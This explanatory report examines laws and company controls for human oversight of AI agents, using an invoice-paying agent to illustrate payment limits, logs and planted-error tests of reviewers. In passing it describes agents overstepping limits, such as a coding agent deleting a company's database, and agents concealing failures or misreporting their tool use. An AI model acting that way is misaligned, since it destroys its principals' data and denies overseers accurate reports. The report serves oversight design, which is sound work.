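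These duties don't apply yet and will probably never cover most coding agents or the bookkeeper's invoice agent, but they show in detail what lawmakers expect of a human overseer.

### What a high-risk system must let a person do

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs and recommend whom to reject, under a recruiter's supervision. Under the current official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the agent in a form that enables the recruiter to:

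- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might make the agent hold every rejection for 24 hours, or tell the hospital to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the agent's autonomy.

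The provider has to enable these five things only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives it much discretion. The provision on automation bias requires the least, because a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, as some of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan apparently did.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

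### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who isn't allowed to reinstate a rejected applicant lacks authority, and one who has only 20 seconds for each application arguably lacks support.

The hospital must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to believe that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Applicants must be told that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and an employer must tell its staff and their representatives before using such a system on them.

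Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, a hospital may control few of these logs and should secure access to the rest in its contract.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the two articles leave a gap, because providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. This reading may be too pessimistic. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures. Article 26 also implies that deployers will implement the measures, since it lets them organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The gap is more serious if the instructions are vague, because a deployer could easily comply on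 paper with an instruction to "ensure suitable human review".

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies cite organisation charts as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the time, knowledge or power to overrule the system.

### Which professional work counts as high-risk

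A system can be high-risk because its intended use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Some medical devices fall into the second group.

| Work given to the AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes |
| Deciding on promotion or dismissal, or monitoring employees' performance | Yes |
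| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit category excludes it |
| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Pricing car insurance | Not listed |
| Helping a judge research and apply the law | Yes |
| Helping a law firm research a case or draft a contract | Not listed |
| Prioritising emergency patients | Yes |
| Writing software, paying invoices or auditing accounts | Not listed |

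The list of high-risk uses is based on effects on individuals' safety and rights, so an agent can do enormous damage to a business without counting as high-risk. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing work that isn't on the list.

Small differences in a task can change whether an AI system is high-risk. In an example from the European Commission, a public authority's system that invites people to preventive screenings such as mammograms is high-risk if it evaluates whether they are eligible, but a system that only identifies people who need preventive care generally is not.

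An exception also applies to listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that only converts CVs into a common format. *High risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the exception never covers a listed system that profiles individuals. An agent that ranks nurses by their predicted performance would therefore stay high-risk even if a recruiter made every final decision.

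General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can pay invoices and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this version in May for consultation.

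On a literal reading, a company that used such an agent only for invoices would still be deploying a high-risk system. Providers therefore have good reason to exclude hiring, credit and similar uses everywhere. If the hospital then used the agent to rank nurses anyway, it would change the agent's intended purpose and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The original provider must normally help a company in that position, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

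### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, EU lawmakers postponed them through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The omnibus did not change what the articles require.

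Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Most of the standards are still missing. By October 2026, the EU had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Systems on the market before the relevant date, and later copies of them, are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, and providers and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Providers have an incentive to release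 agents before the deadline and describe later updates as minor.

Article 4 already applies to every company that uses AI at work, including the bookkeeper's employer. It used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Since the omnibus, companies must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The employer could probably comply by offering the bookkeeper a short course, even if the bookkeeper still couldn't recognise the agent's typical mistakes.

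### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

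Companies can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018. The authorities warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must have some actual influence on it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. In the case, a bank had refused a loan to an applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA refused to give the applicant details of how it had calculated the score, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

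The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask for an explanation only from the bank, which did not have one, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to give it.

SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but the reasoning plausibly applies within one organisation. Suppose the hospital's agent recommends rejecting 360 of 400 applicants. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds confirming each rejection would finish in two hours, whereas reading each of those applications for five minutes would take 30 hours. If the recruiter almost always confirms without reading, the hospital has probably made automated decisions and needs one of the three legal grounds, even though the recruiter confirmed each rejection under their own name.

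The judgment did not give a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that it is. A recruiter who reads every application and agrees with 98% of the recommendations may have a good agent. The hospital would need other evidence, such as the recruiter's written reasons. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's review before it blocked certain drivers was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now makes "meaningful human involvement" the explicit test.

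The GDPR protects only individuals, so Article 22 would not help a supplier company whose invoice the bookkeeper's agent refused to pay. Article 22 also stops applying once a person actually reviews the decision, even if they do so badly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could rely on the contract ground to automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

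### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework covers both the bookkeeper's invoice agent and PocketOS's coding agent because it isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses.

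Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four parts. Companies should first choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. They should then make people meaningfully accountable by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. The other two parts cover technical controls and the responsibilities of the people who use the agents.

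Article 14 mainly covers what a person can do while a system runs, whereas Singapore's framework starts with what the agent should be able to do. For example, a company using an invoice agent might remove its power to edit bank details and require approval for payments above $20,000. The restriction on bank details works even when the bookkeeper is tired, but the approval step depends on the bookkeeper's attention. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework warns of automation bias towards agents that have been reliable in the past. The framework therefore also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective, which Article 14 does not expressly require.

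The framework is voluntary, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Companies face no fine for ignoring it, though a court might one day use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Duties on named senior managers

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom hold named executives responsible for parts of the business. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can penalise a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

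In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a developer's accuracy figures for an AI agent without testing them could similarly be found not to have taken reasonable steps.

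The regime places responsibility on senior people who control budgets, staffing and suppliers. This makes it harder to turn a junior reviewer into a moral crumple zone, because investigators also have to ask who decided that one person could review 2,000 payments a day. Managers must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegated work effectively. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a manager can't satisfy this rule by naming the agent as the delegate.

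However, the regime gives little guidance on what counts as reasonable supervision of an agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI. Fines on individuals are also small compared with those on firms. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the £48.65 million that regulators fined TSB. The prospect of losing a career in finance may deter executives more than a fine.

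The EU's AI Act also relies partly on financial supervision, since a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meets Article 26's general duty to monitor a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice that covers internal responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for a deployer's overseers but doesn't list these resources.

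### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules that require oversight assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often can't. He found three approaches:

| What the policy does | Green's objection |
|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by a machine | A superficial human role is enough to comply |
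| Stresses that officials may overrule the system | They often follow it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right |
| Requires meaningful human input | Explanations and training do not reliably make people better at spotting errors |

Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency would not tolerate wrongly refusing more than 2% of claims, and its new AI agent wrongly refuses 8%. The agency assumes that reviewers will catch four in five of these errors, which would bring the rate down to 1.6%, so it deploys the agent. If reviewers catch only 30%, the agency wrongly refuses 5.6% of claims. Without the promise of human review, it would have rejected the agent. When the errors come to light, the agency can blame the reviewers who approved them, and the supplier can point out that its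 product only made recommendations.

There is some evidence that human oversight works. The physicians who used CORA mostly kept their correct answers when it contradicted them, and Yan's participants stopped many of an agent's overreaching actions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that there is no such evidence. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so a regulator can't assume that a legally required reviewer will catch most errors.

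Green studied government algorithms, so his argument applies less directly to a company that bears its own losses. A company that pays a fraudster, for example, has a reason to find out whether its checks work. But a hospital that wrongly rejects a nurse may never learn of the mistake, and the nurse suffers most of the harm. That situation is much closer to the cases Green had in mind.

The final AI Act addresses some of these criticisms. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal (2022)* criticized the draft for saying little about the overseers' own responsibilities. The Act now requires deployers to choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. This should help where oversight fails because reviewers lack training or power, but it won't help much where competent reviewers miss errors that are rare, well hidden or buried among hundreds of approvals.

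### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Even an attentive reviewer can be too slow. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. If an invoice agent makes a payment every two seconds, and the bookkeeper takes three minutes to read an alert and press "stop", the agent makes another 90 payments in that time.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse it. Someone has to specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has made a payment or sent an email. Stopping an agent can also cause problems. If the invoice agent is stopped after updating 30 suppliers' records and paying 12 of them, somebody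 has to work out which payments to finish.

Baum and colleagues want people to set an agent's limits in advance, because slowing it down enough for a person to follow would remove much of the reason for using it. For instance, a limit of five payments an hour to new accounts would take effect before the bookkeeper had read the alert. These limits need to be explicit. A manager can rely on an employee's professional training and clear up misunderstandings in conversation, but neither works reliably with an agent.

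Baum and colleagues think setting an agent's limits in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14. The text partly supports them, because it lets providers build oversight measures into a system before sale and requires those measures to suit the system's level of autonomy. But it also requires that a person can monitor the system and stop it, so limits set in advance can supplement live oversight but not replace it. Such limits can also create an illusion of control if the person who writes them doesn't foresee what the agent will do.

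### Do any of these rules demand proof?

Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm, with empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit the case to public review before adopting it. In the benefits example, the agency would have had to measure the 30% catch rate first, and the agent would have failed. The proposal turns on who has to produce the evidence, and existing rules ask for something weaker:

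| Rule | What the organisation must have | Does it have to prove beforehand that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers | A design that people can oversee effectively, and a written assessment of the measures needed | Not expressly |
| AI Act, deployers | Competent overseers with authority and support | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real human influence, if it wants to fall outside the article | No, disputes usually arise after a decision |
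| Singapore's framework | Checkpoints and regular audits of oversight | No, the framework is voluntary |
| UK senior-manager regime | A named manager who takes reasonable steps | No, the regulator investigates after a failure |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a provider who relies on human review to control a risk must test the review too, but this requirement is not explicit in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that providers mostly assess their own compliance, without approval from a regulator before sale. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers, including banks that score individuals' credit, to assess the effect on people's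 rights before first use, but they only have to describe how they will carry out oversight.

One objection to requiring proof that oversight works is that the result may not last. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a short test with fresh reviewers would have overstated their performance. An update to the agent could also produce mistakes that reviewers have never seen. An organisation would therefore have to repeat the test, which a small company may be unable to afford for every agent. Limiting the requirement to decisions that could seriously harm someone would reduce the cost.

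Medical device regulators already ask for evidence about how people use a device. If a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that the maker test the device before sale, in realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each main group of users. These tests usually examine whether people can operate the device safely, rather than whether they notice when it is wrong. A regulator could extend the tests by including some wrong outputs and counting how many of them users catch.

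## How compliance controls can keep people in charge

A company can test its reviewers with planted errors without waiting for a regulator to ask. It can use the results to decide how much an agent may do alone and which work people should still check.

Suppose a manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Matching each one to an order by hand takes six minutes, or 1,000 hours a month in total. An agent now does the matching and prepares the payments. During a three-month trial, it pays nothing by itself. Four employees divide the invoices between them and check every one, which takes three minutes per invoice, so the trial saves only half the time. After the trial, the company wants the agent to pay most invoices without human review.

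### Limits by amount and reversibility

After the trial, the company sets these limits:

| Invoice | Number a month | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000, matches the order, known supplier and bank account | 8,500 | Pay after a 24-hour delay |
| $1,000 to $20,000, otherwise the same | 1,100 | Prepare the payment for one person to approve |
| Over $20,000, or doesn't match the order | 200 | Prepare the payment for two people to approve |
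| New supplier or changed bank details, any amount | 200 | Hold the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier |

The size of a payment limits how much a mistake can lose, but people can only correct the mistake if the payment is reversible. If the company overpays a regular supplier by $5,000, it will probably get a credit on the next invoice. If it pays $900 to a fraudster, the money is probably gone. So when a supplier's bank details change, someone needs to confirm the change by phone, however small the invoice, using a number that didn't come from the email announcing it. The 24-hour delay gives people a day to cancel small payments and causes almost no disruption, because most invoices aren't due for weeks.

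A limit on each invoice doesn't limit the total. A fraudster who learned of the $1,000 threshold could send twenty invoices for $990 each. The company therefore also caps what the agent can pay one supplier in a week and all suppliers in a day. If small invoices average $300, the agent normally pays about $120,000 per working day, so a daily cap of $150,000 would stop a runaway agent without interrupting ordinary work. The payment system should enforce these caps, because an agent may fail to follow a limit that exists only in its instructions.

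### Who approves and who can stop the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the reviewer's role and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A plant manager who needs a delivery next week has a reason to approve the supplier's invoice without checking it carefully, and so does a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many invoices they clear.

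The agent's access needs similar separation. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), based on interviews with ten practitioners who govern AI in large organisations and a survey of 370 executives, reports that agents usually run with the access rights of the person who created them. (Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.) A healthcare practitioner described how someone without access to patient records could reach them through an agent built by a colleague with access. If the manufacturer's finance director set up the invoice agent under their own account, a junior clerk might be able to use it to make payments that only the director may authorise. The agent should have a separate account that can pay invoices but can't edit bank details, the agent's limits or its log.

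Reviewers need to understand the work they are checking. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result supports choosing an experienced bookkeeper as a reviewer over someone who mainly knows the software.

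The company makes its payments manager the agent's named owner. An owner without enough time, information and power would mostly be there to take the blame, so the manager gets half a day a week for the role, with other duties removed to make room, and can see the bank's records directly instead of relying on the agent's reports. The manager can stop the agent, and any payments still waiting out the 24-hour delay, without asking anyone. Late fees caused by a stop shouldn't come out of the manager's budget. Every three months, the manager stops the agent on an ordinary afternoon while a colleague times how long payments keep going out.

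### What the log must show an outsider

Suppose an auditor asks in June why the company paid a particular invoice in January. To answer without relying on anyone's memory, the log needs:

- the invoice and email as they arrived, and the order and delivery records as they stood at the time
- the version of the model, its instructions and the permissions it had
- each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back
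- the old and new values of anything it changed
- what the approver saw on the screen, what they decided, when and why
- the bank's confirmation of the payment.

Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they often found a trace of the agent's reasoning and tool use more valuable than an ordinary log of inputs and outputs. They also wanted to know which user and permissions the agent was working with. The written reasoning is the least reliable part of the trace. If the agent wrote that it had compared the bank details with the supplier's file, but the record of its tool use shows it never opened the file, the auditor should rely on the record.

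Companies may overlook what the approver saw. If the screen showed only a familiar name and a total, it isn't fair to hold the approver responsible for an account number that wasn't shown.

The company should keep the log in a system the agent can't alter. To test the log, the company can give an outside accountant the entries for ten payments, including two that were wrong, and ask why the company made each one. If the accountant has to phone the payments team for an explanation, the log is incomplete.

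### Measuring the human check

Many organisations depend on people to judge an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A company that doesn't test its reviewers can't know how many errors they miss.

During the trial, an employee outside the payments team plants 40 wrong invoices among the real ones. Some have an altered account number, some are duplicates under a new invoice number, and some charge more than the agreed price. The payment system blocks them if a reviewer approves them. The reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 75%. Luck has a considerable effect on such a small test. With $\hat p = 0.75$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

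$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

or about 60% to 86%. If 1% of the 10,000 real invoices are wrong, reviewers miss about 25 of the 100 errors each month, and the interval allows for anything from 14 to 40.

To find out whether 1% is the right figure, the company picks 300 invoices at random and has someone match them again from scratch. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

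$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A sample without errors is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but one sample is much less useful for measuring the rate. If it contains three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the company should combine samples from several months. It should also sample the agent's work before reviewers correct it. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and reviewers correct three-quarters of those errors, only 0.25% of invoices are still wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain an error about 53% of the time.

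Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage and records whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers' scores on the planted images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability, although finding a knife in a bag is a different task from noticing a wrong account number.

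The airport data also show why a company shouldn't rank its reviewers on a few planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that each officer had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers (a reliability of 0.7). They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the individual. Their formula for a test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$ is

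$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

It gives about 170 as the number of images needed to reach 0.8, and about 390 to reach 0.9. The manufacturer's four reviewers each see ten planted errors a month, so if the airport figures apply, each reviewer would need more than three years to reach 0.9. The company can use the monthly result to judge the team, but not to decide individual bonuses.

Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images. About a third either had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Reviewers who learn to recognise the fakes can score well while missing real errors. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by copying mistakes the agent has made.

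It should also spread the planted errors over the month. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The extra alertness seems to fade quickly, though the numbers are small.

### Why a falling override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. If they reject only invoices that are really wrong, it equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose it falls from 0.75% in the first month of the trial to 0.3% in the third. The agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely:

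| Month and explanation | Error rate | Catch rate | Invoices rejected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1% | 75% | 75 | 25 |
| Third month, better agent | 0.4% | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| Third month, tired reviewers | 1% | 30% | 30 | 70 |

The company sees 30 rejections either way. It can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors, because alert reviewers would still catch about 30 of the 40 and tired reviewers only about 12.

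Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Their confidence was much less informative than the time they spent. For 79% of the missed defects, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention would probably reveal little.

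### Fewer and larger decisions

Before anyone sees an invoice, ordinary software can check its arithmetic, look for duplicates and compare the account number with the one on file for the supplier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. An automated check also did far better than people in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

Suppose the software catches 60% of the manufacturer's errors and reviewers catch 75% of whatever is left in the invoices they check. An error costs $150 on average on a small invoice the agent could pay alone, and $4,000 on any of the other 1,500. With 1% of each group wrong, the options compare as follows:

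| Who checks | Errors paid a month | Cost of errors | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 25 | $18,200 | 500 hours |
| Software, then people check everything | 10 | $7,300 | 500 hours |
| Software, then people check only the other 1,500 | about 36 | $11,100 | 75 hours |

The third option lets the most errors through but costs less money and takes less time than the first. Compared with the second, it costs about $3,800 more in errors but saves 425 hours, so it is better if an hour of checking costs more than $9. The errors that software misses may be harder for people to spot too, so the company should spend some of the saved time on the larger invoices. Doubling the time on each of these to six minutes would take only another 75 hours.

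### Remedies for tired or rusty reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list more than twenty ways to keep supervisors alert and competent. Researchers have tested some of them, but mostly on people who weren't supervising agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most work on human oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual.

Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's is probably the best-tested of the remedies below. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. When the simulated AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it. The three methods did not differ significantly, so deciding first may work no better than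 a pause. People with no AI did best on the meals the AI got wrong, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people assigned one of the three methods.

People may also abandon a correct first judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 lay people judged mock criminal cases. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66% were right at first and 43% were right after seeing it. Of those who saw the assessment first, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed it, which is not significantly lower than 43%.

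Answering first doesn't clearly help professionals either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 US physicians on diagnostic cases. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, which wasn't a significant difference. But the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was good at these cases, so the physicians had less bad advice to resist. It also seemed to adapt its supposedly independent analysis to what the physician had written, so the manufacturer shouldn't show the agent a reviewer's view before asking for its own.

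*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 373 people in which three measures of this general kind failed to reduce the AI's influence on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In some settings, there may also be little harm to prevent. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestion.

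Asking one good question may take less effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these reduced over-reliance less, and asking both kinds may not have helped at all. The manufacturer's approval screen could ask what the agent has assumed about a large invoice, such as that the goods have arrived.

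In batch review, the approver sees a completed set of related actions together, such as all of one supplier's invoices for the month. This should make duplicates easier to spot, but little direct evidence supports it. Mitchell and colleagues cite an anonymous online handbook and the browser studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used the display found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

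The evidence for rotation is stronger, though it doesn't come from people who supervise AI agents. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports that people who watch for rare targets often get worse within 30 minutes. Airport officers with a high workload got worse after ten minutes. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed positions about every 20 minutes. Reading invoices is more varied than watching X-rays, so the manufacturer would have to find its own interval by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

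The evidence that regular practice without AI preserves skills is indirect. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas less often after it was introduced than before, even though they still did many examinations without it. The Norwegian trial found no clear decline. A company can't learn from either study how many invoices a month a bookkeeper must process without AI to stay competent. Mitchell and colleagues cite an editorial to support retraining experts.

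Their last remedy here is to compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log. The experiments they cite show that agents sometimes conceal failures, which is a good reason to audit them, but the experiments didn't test how well auditors perform. The manufacturer can also test the agent by deleting an invoice file and asking for a summary of it. An honest agent reports that the file is missing.

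Bookkeepers can serve several of these purposes at once by taking turns matching the monthly sample of 300 invoices without seeing the agent's answers. This takes 30 hours and lets them record their own view first, practise the work and measure the agent's error rate.

### How compliance fails

A company can keep records of every approval without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), human oversight is the most often proposed safeguard in AI-assisted investigations and the least evaluated. One team designed careful checkpoints but did not test whether analysts caught errors at them. In another study, ten expert reviewers judged fabricated threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

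"Human review" can also cover very little of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that people at leading AI developers review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. Reviewing 0.01% of the manufacturer's invoices would mean checking one a month, although the developers' monitoring looks for harmful behaviour rather than checking accuracy. People who read only what a monitor flags can't learn what it misses, so they also need to read a random sample.

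Thorough oversight is even harder when a company has many agents. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that employees in some companies had created thousands of agents with simple building tools, and that it was difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. They worried about agents that kept giving themselves new tasks and had no clear owner to switch them off. Most wanted a complete inventory first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. If the manufacturer had 200 agents and each owner spent half a day a week on one, oversight would take the equivalent of 20 full-time employees. The manufacturer would have to retire some agents and reserve this level of oversight for those that can do serious damage.

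Measures of oversight can become unreliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. A reviewer can raise their catch rate by rejecting every slightly unusual invoice, so the company should also count correct invoices that reviewers reject. Reviewers can lengthen their recorded review times by leaving an invoice open while they do something else. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on planted images, which gives officers more reason to learn what the fakes look like.

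Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. More intrusive monitoring may not help. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' heart rates and eye movements, and neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Participants who caught a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so software that flags idle keyboards would tend to flag the people who catch defects. The manufacturer can learn what it needs from reviewers' decisions, their review times and how many planted errors they catch, all reported for the team as a whole.

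Controls can also take more time than the automation saves. Requiring someone to match all 10,000 invoices before seeing the agent's version would take 1,000 hours, as long as doing the work without an agent. The arrangement described here takes about 230 hours a month. That includes six minutes for each of the 1,500 larger or riskier invoices, plus time for second approvals, the random sample, planted errors and the owner's work.

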